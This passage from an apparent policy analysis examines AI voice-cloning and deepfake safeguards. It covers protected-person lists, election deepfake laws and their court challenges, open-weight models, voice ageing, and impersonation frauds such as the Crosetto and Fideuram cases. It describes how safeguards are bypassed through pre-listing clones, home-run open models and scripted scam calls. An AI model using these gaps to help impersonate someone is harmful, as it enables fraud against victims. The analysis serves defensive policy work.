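Even with an opt-in rule, the app had to recognise people who had not opted in. Users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* reports that on October 20, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies. The company said it had strengthened its guardrails and would respond "expeditiously" to complaints. Cranston was already famous, so the failure was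 in enforcement and not caused by an out-of-date list. But recognition is probably hardest for people who are new to the system.

OpenAI applied the reverse rule to the dead, allowing users to depict historical figures without permission, and many made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. His daughter Bernice King objected, and by October 17 OpenAI had paused depictions of him (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr.*). The company said there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that estates and authorised representatives could ask it to stop. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted it was unclear how OpenAI would tell a public figure from a historical one, or whether each family would have to apply separately.

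Under these rules, a celebrity's death could turn a blocked likeness into a permitted one. Rosenberg notes in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that OpenAI still allowed likenesses of dead celebrities after the October changes, leaving their estates to search for misuse and complain about it. King's estate could get a joint statement from OpenAI within weeks of the launch. The family of someone who became known only because of how they died would have a harder time, and might not know it could ask.

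OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published in March, again made protection depend on whether a person was a public figure. It allowed users to make videos from photographs of family and friends if they declared that they had the person's consent. OpenAI applied stricter guardrails to these videos and continued to block public figures who had not opted in. The first check for private people therefore relied on the user's honesty, unlike the block on public figures. Someone who was becoming a public figure would have had the weaker protection until OpenAI noticed. The arrangement ended when OpenAI withdrew Sora on April 26, 2026.

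### Laws that protect candidates before a vote

State legislators in the US have also tied protection to public status, and many have added a time limit. Twenty-nine states had election deepfake laws in effect in August 2026, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* found in January that more than half of such laws applied only within a set number of days before an election. The most common period is 90 days, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Maryland's ban applies all year.

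A time limit also creates gaps. If a law of this kind had applied for 90 days before each of Mamdani's two elections, it would have lapsed the day after his primary victory and resumed on August 6. It would not have covered fakes of him during those six weeks, or between the general election and his inauguration.

California's AB 2839 applied for 120 days before an election and, in special cases, for 60 days afterwards (JURIST, *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election*, 2024). It covered deceptive fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and it extended to elected officials and the officials who run elections. The law would have protected a town clerk who counts votes against a fake confession of fraud that undermined confidence in the result, but not against someone cloning the clerk's voice to ask the treasurer for money.

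The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited the Biden robocalls as an example of the danger. But he held that the law discriminated by topic and viewpoint, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. It also let almost anyone who received a fake sue. He suggested narrower rules, such as a ban on false statements about when and where to vote.

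The same judge had already struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates close to elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). California has appealed. The challengers filed their answer in March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents one of them.

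Minnesota's law has so far survived a court challenge. It bans realistic deepfakes made without the depicted person's consent and shared within 90 days before an election, if the intent is to injure a candidate or influence the result. The person depicted does not have to be a candidate, so the law covers more people than its purpose suggests. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026). One challenger lacked standing because he labelled his videos as parody, which put them outside the law. The other, a state legislator, had voted for the law and then waited 16 months to sue. The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The case is now on hold for possible coordination with a similar challenge by X Corp. (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Ellison*,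 2024).

Elsewhere, the challengers have mostly won. Hawaii's law applied from February of each election year until the general election. On January 30, 2026, three days before it was due to take effect again, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled against it in *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reports that the judge found the law vague and too broad, because it punished a mere risk of harm and the state had not shown that existing laws were inadequate.

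In Montana, a political committee sent flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. On September 16, 2026, a federal judge barred the state from enforcing its law against the committee and its treasurer, but left it in force for everyone else, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

ElevenLabs and OpenAI can still keep a list and refuse a voice after these rulings, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. Protecting more people would not be enough to satisfy the judges. Hawaii's law covered fakes of any individual in election advertising, and it still failed in court. The judges in California and Hawaii pointed to existing defamation laws, which apply all year and do not require the victim to be running for office.

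## Recordings and clones made before a person becomes prominent

Adding a new mayor to a provider's list on election night does nothing about clones of the mayor's voice that people made the week before. ElevenLabs says it screens audio samples when users upload them to create clones, but that check can't stop a clone someone made while the speaker was still unknown.

How much a later listing helps depends on what the impersonator has kept. If they have only a recording and upload it for cloning to a provider that has since listed the speaker, the provider's check can still catch it. If they have a clone stored in a provider's account, the provider can disable it, but only if it compares its stored voices with the list again or checks the speech they generate. No provider can check or disable a clone that was made with an open-weight model and is kept on the user's own machine.

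### Clones that a provider already stores

ElevenLabs may have had this problem as soon as it introduced its list. Fortune (2024) reported in January that the company's website still allowed some clones of public figures. Users could therefore have had clones of politicians' voices in their accounts when the company introduced the list, and ElevenLabs has not said what it did with any such clones.

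ElevenLabs doesn't make clear when the safeguard runs. On its help page, the company says that it prevents "the creation of specific voice clones" and that banned voices are "no longer usable". In late 2024, it said it blocked listed voices "from being generated", and an older safety page mentions preventing "the creation of content" with high-risk voices. The last two phrases could mean that ElevenLabs checks speech as its models produce it, or they could loosely describe the upload check. The company doesn't say whether it rescans old clones after adding a name to the list.

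ElevenLabs appears to have the technical means to find and disable existing clones of a person it has just added to its protected list. Users can already search its voice library with an audio clip to find similar voices. The company can also switch voices off centrally. Its *What are Legacy voices?* explains that it has retired some older voices and that software requesting one of them automatically gets a replacement.

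Other providers also keep the data they would need for a rescan. Typecast's *Instant cloning* says that its server computes a speaker embedding from each sample and stores the original audio. Workflow Corporation, which runs a small cloning service, rereads the user's saved clip each time it generates speech with an instant clone. But it tells users that it does no voice identification or speaker matching, a privacy promise it would have to drop before it could enforce any list.

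A rescan would take little computing power, but it would produce many false matches. Suppose a provider stores 10 million clones and adds 100 names after an election. The rescan would then require a billion comparisons, and if 1 in 100,000 is a false match, it would produce about 10,000 false matches.

Disabling a working clone also does more harm than refusing a new one. An audiobook producer could lose a narrator's voice halfway through a book, and a patient who can no longer speak couldn't read a script aloud to get their cloned voice back. But nobody is waiting for an upload to finish during a rescan, so employees could review the matches before disabling any clones.

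A check during generation could also cover clones that the provider doesn't store. In Google Cloud's *Chirp 3*, a custom voice is a "voice cloning key", a string of text that the customer keeps and supplies when requesting speech. Google can't rescan keys that only its customers hold, but its service still generates the speech and could compare the voice with an up-to-date list each time. Rescanning and checking during generation both work less well when the software runs outside the provider's servers. ElevenLabs' October 2026 use policy also applies to offline and on-device arrangements, where the company may not see what customers generate.

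If a service doesn't rescan clones or check them during generation, the person depicted has to complain. ElevenLabs accepts reports from anyone who believes somebody has used their voice without consent, and it can remove the content or close the account. However, people have no way of knowing about an unused clone in a stranger's account.

In April 2026, US Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED what share of flagged users they detected before their tools generated a nonconsensual voice, and what share afterwards, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). Those figures would show how often providers act too late.

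### Clones that nobody can recall

On August 25, 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, an open speech model that can produce 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* project page, the company removed the code on September 5 after finding that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". Users had already made copies by then, and in August 2026 the *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, still offered a re-upload of the large version. The terms on that page prohibit impersonating anyone without "explicit, recorded consent", but a person running the model at home can ignore them.

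If a developer built a protected-person list into software like this, a user with all the files could remove the check, and a copy downloaded before an election would still contain the old list.

With open-weight models, a fraudster also doesn't need to clone a voice in advance. They can keep a recording, or find one online later, and clone the voice on their own computer after the speaker becomes famous. Clones made before the speaker is added to a protected list are mainly useful to people who want to keep using a hosted service, perhaps because it is easier or sounds better.

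Developers have more control before they release a model. The French company Mistral published model files for its Voxtral speech system in March 2026. In tests described in *Voxtral TTS* (2026), native speakers preferred its cloned voices to those of ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of comparisons. But Mistral left out the encoder, the part that turns a reference recording into a form the model can use. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* notes that voice cloning therefore fails with the public files, and that only the built-in voices work. Customers who wanted a custom voice had to use Mistral's own platform, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*.

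This restriction protects people who are already prominent and those who become prominent years later, as long as nobody rebuilds the missing part. Microsoft did something similar with a later, real-time version of VibeVoice. To reduce the risk of deepfakes, it supplied a fixed set of voices in an embedded format and asked anyone who wanted a different voice to contact the team.

Such restrictions help only if other developers adopt them too. Qwen's open-weight model, for example, allows cloning. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) warns that the cloning model it describes may enable impersonation. It recommends that developers document speakers' consent to the use of their recordings in training as part of any release, and that they consider watermarks and tools for detecting synthetic speech. These measures apply regardless of who is impersonated, but watermarks and detection help only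 after someone has made the fake.

### How well an old recording matches a present voice

Voices change with age, so a system that compares a new senator's recent speeches with a recording made ten years earlier might not recognise the speaker as the same person. Several research groups have measured how quickly this happens.

*VoxAging* (Ai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of 293 people from YouTube and the Chinese video site Bilibili, covering up to 17 years. *Speaker Verification Across Ages* (Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2023) uses interviews with American celebrities. *VoxKnesset* (Marmor, Zulti and colleagues, 2026) uses official recordings of 393 members of Israel's parliament, which are probably the closest to what a provider would have for a legislator. The table shows the equal error rate for different lengths of time between the two recordings being compared. For *VoxAging*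 and *VoxKnesset*, it gives the results of the strongest system tested.

| Speakers | Same year | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers on YouTube (Ai and colleagues) | 2.89% | 3.24% | 3.87% | – |
| American men (Singh and colleagues) | 1.60% | 2.98% | 3.49% | – |
| American women (Singh and colleagues) | 1.59% | 3.05% | 3.89% | – |
| Israeli legislators (Marmor and colleagues) | 2.15% | – | – | 4.58% |

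Error rates rise by between a third and nearly two and a half times over 10 to 15 years, but the systems still recognise most speakers. Some of the increase may come from new microphones and rooms, as Marmor and colleagues acknowledge for their own recordings. Singh and colleagues also tested Finnish speakers and found error rates of 19% for men and 22% for women after about 20 years. After 40 years the rates were 52% and 41%, close to guessing, though only 13 people in the collection had recordings that far apart.

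A list may do worse than these rates suggest because it uses a fixed match threshold. Singh and colleagues found that ageing lowers similarity scores between recordings of the same speaker but barely affects scores between different speakers, so it causes missed matches without adding many false ones. They estimate that among American speakers, ten years of ageing closes about 10% of the gap between the average same-speaker and different-speaker scores for men, and about 30% for women. Ai and colleagues also found a larger effect on women in English. Over ten years, the error rate rose from 4.15% to 6.77% for women and from 3.54% to 4.09% for men. In Finnish, men's scores fell faster than women's.

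Ai and colleagues found that, in a sample of ten English speakers, average similarity to the earliest recording fell below 0.5 after about ten years. A provider that set its threshold at 0.6 would miss a typical recording of that age. The provider could avoid this by storing reference recordings from different years, if it can find them. For someone who has just won their first election, the only old references may be the same meeting videos that an impersonator would use.

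Face recognition stays more accurate over time than voice recognition. The face recognition system that Ai and colleagues used for comparison had an error rate of 1.52% after ten years, lower than any of their voice systems had even when those compared two recordings from the same year.

An old sample is also less useful to an impersonator, because the clone sounds like the person at the age they were when recorded. None of these researchers tested whether listeners would notice. But people accept most clones made from recent samples, and software can usually still recognise a voice after ten years. A sample from ten years ago would probably still fool many listeners, especially on the telephone. Software with a strict threshold may therefore fail to match some old recordings that could still be used to deceive people.

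### Public recordings, leaks and stockpiles

Many people who are not famous have years of speech online under their own names. Town councils and school boards post videos of their meetings, local experts appear on podcasts, and finance directors answer analysts' questions on earnings calls. Voicemail greetings often give any caller the owner's name and a few seconds of their voice. For their research collections, Ai and colleagues found hundreds of people with regular videos over several years, and Marmor and colleagues matched 2,300 hours of parliamentary speech to named legislators.

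Fraudsters already use such material. eSecurity Planet's *1.6 Million Voices Stolen* mentions a Florida woman who lost $15,000 after scammers cloned her daughter's voice from social media videos.

Leaks add recordings that people never meant to publish. The "1.6 million voices" in that headline were calls and voicemails from 2020 to 2025, apparently belonging to Hello Gym, a company that serves fitness clubs. A security researcher found 1,605,345 audio files in a database without a password or encryption, according to Website Planet. Some included names, telephone numbers and the reason for the call. Bitdefender's *Hello Gym Data Breach Exposes 1.6 Million Calls and Voicemails Online* reports that the exposure ended within hours of the researcher's disclosure, but it isn't known whether anyone else had found the files, so the evidence doesn't support the word "stolen".

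A larger exposure involved Abceed, an English-learning app. Cybernews researchers found more than 46 million files, most of them users' voice recordings, in publicly accessible cloud storage, as MyBusiness.com reported in *Millions of leaked voice recordings raise new AI fraud risks* (2026).

In a third case, Mercor, which hires contractors to help train AI models, confirmed a security incident in spring 2026. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of the company's data, according to The Record. The samples it posted included two videos that appeared to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems, Fortune (2026) reported. Contractors have sued, and Bindley (2026) wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the exposed material allegedly included recorded job interviews and facial data. Mercor denies the allegations in the lawsuits, according to Teiss.

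None of these incidents shows anyone saving voices to impersonate people who might later become prominent, and there seems to be no documented case elsewhere. OECD's *Tech Giants Sued for Using Voiceprints to Train AI Without Consent* (2026) reports that journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators have accused six technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, of collecting their voices without consent. The alleged collection was on a large scale, but it was for training AI models. The idea that fraudsters are stockpiling the voices of future targets is inferred from how easy recordings are to get and how cheap they are to store.

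A leak would also contain few recordings of future senators. The United States has about 260 million adults and about 540 elected federal officials, so a leak of a million randomly chosen adults' voices would include about two of those officials. It would include about 1,900 of the roughly half a million elected officials at all levels. Leaked recordings are therefore much more likely to help someone impersonate a county clerk than a member of Congress. The names and call details that come with them could also make a fake call to a private person more convincing.

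### From a school board to Congress

In a hypothetical case, school-board member Helen Pruitt runs for Congress in 2026. A provider adds her to its list on July 1, four weeks after she wins her primary. The table shows which misuse the list could have stopped, assuming its matching works.

| Date | Event | Check at upload | Rescan or check at generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | A stranger saves a video of a board meeting in which she speaks | No | No |
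| May 2025 | An angry parent clones her voice in an account with the provider | No | No |
| September 2025 | A third person clones her voice at home with an open-weight model | No | No |
| January 2026 | She announces her candidacy | – | – |
| February 2026 | The parent uses the stored clone for a fake call to her donors | No | No |
| July 1, 2026 | The provider adds her to its list | – | – |
| August 2026 | The stranger uploads the 2021 recording to the provider | Yes | Yes |
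| October 2026 | The parent uses the stored clone to tell voters she has withdrawn | No | Yes |
| October 2026 | The third person sends voters a fake made at home | No | No |

The parent's clone would still work in October if the provider checked only uploads. If the provider had added Pruitt to its list when she announced her candidacy and then rescanned its stored voices, it could also have prevented the February call. A consent check in May 2025 might have stopped the clone from being made, because such a check doesn't depend on whether the person is well known.

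The "yes" for August is less certain than it looks, because the provider's references are probably campaign speeches from 2026, five years newer than the stranger's recording. In Ai and colleagues' results for women, the equal error rate is about a quarter higher for recordings five years apart than for recordings from the same year. The microphone in the school hall may cause more errors than the five-year gap. Even if the check catches the recording, the stranger can still clone the voice at home, as the third person did.

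The third person's clone will still work after Pruitt takes office on January 3, 2027. She could ask platforms to take down the fakes and warn her staff not to act on a call just because it sounds like her.

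## Impersonation of officials, from ministers to sheriff's staff

A fake call from an official works when the listener has a reason to act on what the official says. This authority over a particular listener is different from fame, which is how widely the public recognises the official's name or voice. A defence minister has both. A captain in a county sheriff's office is unknown in most of the country, but a resident has good reason to be afraid if the captain calls to say there is a warrant for her arrest. Providers select names for protected-person lists largely by fame, even though fraudsters pick a voice to suit the person they are calling.

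### Ministers with well-known voices

In early February 2025, fraudsters used the voice of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, to ask some of the country's richest people for money. Reuters' *Italian police freeze cash from AI-voice scam that targeted business leaders* (2025) reports that people posing as ministry officials telephoned first, in calls that appeared to come from government offices in Rome, and then passed the phone to a man they introduced as Crosetto. He asked for money to free Italian journalists supposedly held by kidnappers in the Middle East, and said the government had to hide its role. Another impostor posed as a general, according to LaPresse (2025).

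Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former owner of the football club Inter Milan, believed the callers. He made two transfers of just over €470,000 each, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*, and expected the Bank of Italy to reimburse him. The fraudsters allegedly asked him for another million. Giorgio Armani and Prada's Patrizio Bertelli were among the other targets. ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) reported that Moratti and the families behind the drug company Menarini and the gunmaker Beretta had complained to prosecutors, but that only Moratti had paid.

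Police traced the money to a Dutch bank account and froze it about a week after the transfers. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) confirms that the authorities later recovered the money. Prosecutors investigated two Dutch men, aged 50 and 60, who may have been working for someone else, according to ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025).

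Crosetto's fame probably helped the fraudsters, since Moratti had likely heard him speak on television. But the request also depended on his position as a minister. A film star with an equally familiar voice could not plausibly ask for a secret ransom on behalf of the state, or promise that the central bank would repay it. The supposed officials and the Rome phone numbers had made the call look official before the fake minister spoke.

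A few months later, somebody impersonated Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the impersonator opened an account on the messaging app Signal in mid-June 2025, with a display name that looked like a State Department email address. The impersonator contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails.

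KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* reports that the impersonator was probably trying to get information or access to accounts. One official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated" (Fortune, 2025). Hundreds of millions of people would recognise Rubio's name, but the impersonator approached a handful who could expect messages from the secretary of state as part of their normal work.

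In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Hany Farid said that a user could upload a short clip of Rubio to one of many services and click a button to claim permission. He added that voicemail is particularly effective because it isn't interactive, so the recipient can't test the caller with a question.

Any reasonable list of national figures would include both men. ElevenLabs doesn't publish its list, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered either of them at the time. None of these reports identifies the cloning tool. The impersonators could have used a provider without a list or run an open-weight model on their own computer. If they tried a provider that had listed the voice, they could have got past the check, or switched to another tool after a refusal.

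The two cases show that fraudsters could obtain a usable copy of a very well-known voice a year after ElevenLabs began blocking such voices, though they don't show that any company's matching failed. Moratti's callers had a strong reason to try other tools if one refused them, because a single successful call was worth nearly a million euros.

### A captain's voice and a fake arrest warrant

In October 2026, scammers in central Florida cloned the voice of someone much less famous, Steve Moser of the Osceola County sheriff's office, according to Cole (2026) in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*. They left a resident a voicemail in his voice and also used his picture. The voicemail was part of a common fraud in which a supposed officer tells people they face arrest and then demands payment. Lindsay (2026), in *AI scammers clone deputies’ voices to demand money from Osceola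 County residents*, also says the scammers wanted residents to send money.

Cole mistakenly calls Moser the sheriff. The sheriff is Chris Blackmon, whom Cole quotes in the same article and whom the Florida Sheriffs Association lists in its state directory (*Sheriff Chris Blackmon*). Moser was most likely a captain, since the link to the local News6 story that Cole relied on refers to a "sheriff's captain".

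Moser's rank determines which lists could have covered him. The United States has about 3,000 sheriffs, and a provider could conceivably list them all. That list would have included Blackmon once someone updated it after he became interim sheriff in 2025, but it would not have included Moser.

Osceola County has 437,784 residents, according to the same directory. Even if all of them knew Moser's name, that would be only about 0.13% of the US population. He is obscure nationally, but every county resident has a reason to return his call.

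A similar call in Tennessee succeeded. WTVF's *Rutherford County Sheriff's Office warns of AI bitcoin scam* describes a caller who imitated Captain Will Holton and told a woman there was a warrant for her arrest because she had missed jury duty. The call appeared to come from the sheriff's dispatch number. She withdrew $7,500 from her bank and deposited it into a bitcoin account using a QR code the caller had sent. Then she went to the sheriff's office to speak to Holton, who had no idea anyone was using his name and voice.

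In North Carolina, a woman received a voicemail from a man who said he was a Wake County deputy and asked her to call back about "some urgent legal matters". She called the sheriff's office instead and learned that it was a scam. *Scammers clone Wake County deputy's voice in sophisticated phone scam* (Wilson, 2025) reports that the caller used the name of a former deputy, and that a sergeant confirmed the message sounded like him. The woman could not have known from the message that the deputy had left the job.

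The same sergeant explained that scammers get such voices by calling the sheriff's office and recording whoever answers with a name and rank. They then use the recording in later calls. An employee who has never given a speech or posted a video can therefore supply a sample by answering the phone at work. This weakens the idea that people with few public recordings need less protection.

Fredericksburg Free Press' *Orange County sheriff warns of high-tech impersonation scam* (2025) reports another case, in Virginia, in which callers imitated deputies and a Major M. LaCasse. They told people they had missed grand jury service and demanded thousands of dollars. The sheriff's office attributed the calls to "voice-spoofing technology", which may or may not mean that the callers cloned the major's voice.

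### How much the clone adds

The evidence that the scammers used AI in these local cases comes mainly from sheriff's offices, which had heard a recording or spoken to a victim. Human imitators might have made some of the calls. Cole mentions similar scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania in which the callers sometimes sounded like local officers, though the reports did not explicitly mention cloning.

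It is also unclear how often victims knew the real officer's voice. Most residents have probably never heard a sheriff's captain speak, so a confident stranger could claim the title. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida woman loses $34K in bogus law enforcement phone scam, officials say* describes an Osceola County woman who lost $34,000 to callers posing as law enforcement. The sheriff's office warned that such callers fake their caller ID and talk of warrants or missed jury duty, which may be enough to persuade people without a cloned voice.

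A cloned voice helps a scammer most when the victim has met the officer or tries to verify the message. Someone who doubts a voicemail might find a video of the officer at a community meeting and hear the same voice. Scammers also have little reason not to clone the voice, since it takes only a few seconds of audio and costs almost nothing.

This limits what any safeguard on cloning can achieve, even a perfect consent check. If a provider had refused to clone Holton's voice, the caller could still have used his name and the dispatch number, and the woman might have paid anyway. Blocking the clone could therefore have saved at most $7,500 in that case, and the expected saving is smaller.

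A provider that checked the script would have a better chance of catching some of these calls. The voice changes from county to county, but the story about a warrant and an immediate payment stays much the same. A demand for bitcoin is also a sign of fraud, since police departments do not collect fines that way. The Wake County voicemail would be harder to catch because it asked only for a return call about a legal matter, as a real deputy might.

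Cole notes that impersonating a police officer is a third-degree felony in Florida. The offence is already the same whether a scammer copies a captain or the better-known sheriff, but the law helps only if the police can find the caller.

### Candidates in the 2026 midterms

On October 15, 2026, less than three weeks before the US midterm elections, the FBI warned that scammers could exploit the vote to steal money and personal data. According to Markovic's (2026) summary of the notice, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, fraudsters use candidates' names, logos and slogans to collect fake donations and sell merchandise that never arrives. They also use AI to produce voices, images and messages that imitate candidates, campaigns, government bodies and people the victim trusts.

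In one scheme, victims pay into a "candidate campaign pool" that supposedly returns a profit if the candidate wins, and the fraudsters encourage them to recruit other investors. In another, fraudsters text or email people to say they aren't registered to vote, and send them to a fake state website that collects their details.

Supporters who want a candidate to win have a reason to listen to an appeal for money, even though the candidate can't threaten them with arrest. To these supporters, a candidate for a state legislature may be as persuasive as a senator. The FBI says these schemes have "previously exploited state and local elections", and it made the same point earlier in *Scammers Exploit 2024 US General Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2024).

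Lists work better here than in the sheriff cases, at least for federal races. The two main candidates for each House and Senate seat on the ballot in 2026 totaled fewer than 1,000 people, and their names were public months before the election. A provider with decent recordings could list them all without wrongly blocking many users. But voters also filled more than 6,000 state legislative seats and many local offices that year. Adding those candidates would multiply the length of the list, and many would have few good reference recordings.

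The FBI's warning describes methods but gives no count of cloned candidates, so we can't tell from it how much of this fraud a list of federal candidates would stop. Some of the schemes don't need a candidate's voice, such as the fake registration page, which works with a text message.

Other fraudsters impersonate an institution without copying any particular official. In a separate notice, the FBI warned that criminals were posing as its staff and offering to help people who had already lost money to fraud, using AI-generated videos to make the offer look genuine. If the agent in such a video is invented, there is no real person to put on a list or whose consent a provider could check, so only a rule against deceiving the listener covers the case. The fake general in the Crosetto calls may also have been invented.

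### A mayor and a school principal

Some fakes of officials are meant to turn listeners against the official being impersonated. In November 2023, shortly before Armistice Day, a fake recording spread on social media in which Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, seemed to belittle the weekend's remembrance events and say that a pro-Palestinian march on the Saturday should take priority. It deceived social media users, some of them already angry about the march, and apparently aimed to inflame that anger; it did not ask them for money. Khan later told the BBC that the recording had nearly caused serious disorder. The Metropolitan Police reviewed it and concluded that it was not a criminal offence.

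Khan is well known throughout Britain, so a list of prominent public figures would almost certainly include him, although a list of candidates for prime minister would not. If every major provider had blocked his voice, this fake could have been harder to produce. The recording was dangerous mainly in London that weekend, because Khan was the city's mayor and the march and the ceremonies were about to happen there.

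Two months later, a recording appeared in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to make racist remarks about Black students and antisemitic remarks about the local Jewish community. Few people outside the school and its neighbourhood had heard of him. Several staff members received the recording by email, and one teacher passed it to a student she knew would spread it. It soon reached a large audience on social media.

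Parents and students had good reason to care what the principal thought of them, and many believed the recording. The school district put Eiswert on leave while it investigated. The school got a great many angry calls. Eiswert received threats, and police guarded his home.

Forensic analysts who examined the recording for the police found signs of AI-generated speech, with background noise added afterwards to make it more realistic. In April 2024, police arrested Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director. They said he had made the fake to retaliate against Eiswert, who had begun investigating his possible misuse of school money. A year later, Darien entered an Alford plea to a charge of disrupting school operations, which meant he accepted a conviction without admitting guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail. Eiswert did not return to Pikesville and later ran another school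 in the county.

A colleague can record a principal at any staff meeting and knows which remarks the community would find both believable and unforgivable. Neither advantage depends on the principal being nationally famous. Eiswert became widely known only because of the fake, so a provider that watched the news for names to add to its list would have found him after he had already lost his position at the school.

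### Whom a longer list would still miss

The table shows how three lists would perform in these cases if the provider kept them up to date. Each list contains everyone on the previous one, plus others.

| Person copied | National leaders | Adding other prominent people | Adding all elected officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Crosetto, defence minister | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marco Rubio, secretary of state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
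| Sadiq Khan, mayor of London | No | Yes | Yes |
| A first-time candidate for a state legislature | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Steve Moser, Osceola County sheriff's office | No | No | No |
| Will Holton, sheriff's captain | No | No | No |
| M. LaCasse, sheriff's major | No | No | No |
| Former Wake County deputy | No | No | No |
| Eric Eiswert, school principal | No | No | No |

A provider that listed all of the roughly half a million elected officials in the United States would wrongly block a large share of innocent users. It would still miss every sheriff's employee and the principal, because sheriffs appoint their captains and deputies, and school districts appoint their principals. To cover them, the provider would have to add hundreds of thousands of police officers and a similarly large number of school staff. Even then, the Wake County deputy would drop off the list on leaving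 the job, unless the provider kept former employees too.

These cases are not a random sample, so the five clear failures in nine rows are not evidence of how common such impersonations are. The public may also hear about AI impersonations of deputies more often than those of building inspectors, because sheriff's offices have press officers and a duty to warn residents. An inspector who can close a restaurant has a great deal of authority over its owner, but might never learn that a fraudster had used the inspector's voice to demand a fee.

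A person's authority depends on who answers the phone, so a provider would struggle to rank people by authority instead of fame. A scammer using Holton's voice would gain little by calling a family in Oregon but could take thousands of dollars from one in Murfreesboro, the Tennessee city where he works. When a user uploads a recording of him, the provider has the audio and perhaps the user's account history, but it doesn't know whom the user will call.

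## Fraud with the cloned voices of executives, lawyers and relatives

A sheriff's captain has authority over the residents of one county, a company's outside lawyer perhaps over three or four people in its finance department, and a daughter over her parents. Fraudsters cloned the voices of lawyers and relatives like these in 2026. One bank sent them about a hundred times the nearly €1 million that Massimo Moratti paid to the fake Guido Crosetto.

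### The Fideuram fraud

Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, manages about €450 billion. In February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) recounts what followed, based on *Corriere della Sera*'s investigation. The sender asked for nearly €100 million in urgent transfers so that Intesa would not miss a deal abroad, and claimed that technical problems kept Intesa from paying directly. According to Il Post, the amount was normal for such deals.

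Molesini then took a call from a man who introduced himself as Paolo Nastasi, head of the Italian arm of the law firm A&O Shearman, and offered to act as intermediary. Molesini knew Nastasi and recognised his voice. The fraudsters had cloned it, and the real Nastasi knew nothing about the call, as il Giornale reported in *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Emails that seemed to come from the law firm gave the names and account details of companies. On Molesini's instructions, the finance director sent about €95 million, most of it to China and Hong Kong.

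The fraudsters impersonated Messina, the better-known man, in writing, which requires no cloning tool. He runs the country's largest bank, and a provider could reasonably put him on a list of prominent people. The voice they cloned was that of a lawyer known to business clients but not to the general public. Even with flawless matching, a provider with a list of politicians, celebrities and leading executives would still have cloned the lawyer's voice.

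Zazoom's *Una telefonata dall'ad di Intesa* (2026), a summary of an article in *Il Fatto Quotidiano*, gives a different account of the fraud, in which the first contact was a WhatsApp call in an AI-generated voice. The headline attributes the call to Intesa's chief executive, Messina. If this is right, a list that included Messina might have blocked one of two clones. But Reuters, which spoke to two people familiar with the matter, also describes a written message, so it is more likely that only one voice was cloned. Even if a list had blocked a clone of Messina, the fraudsters could have sent a text instead.

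The lawyer's call seemed to confirm the request. Someone who gets a strange request from the head of the parent company may want to hear about it from another person, and the fraudsters provided one whose voice Molesini trusted. They used WhatsApp, the telephone and email, so several separate sources appeared to support the request, although the same group controlled them all.

Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm after the money had left. A bank in China blocked more than €40 million and sent it back. Milan prosecutors, working with colleagues in Lisbon, found another €13 million in a Portuguese bank, and a judge ordered its seizure. Reuters reports that about €53 million was recovered and €36 million is missing, which the fraudsters converted into cryptocurrency. Those figures total only €89 million. The amount returned from China may be larger than the rounded €40 million, since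 il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) gives €59 million as the total recovered.

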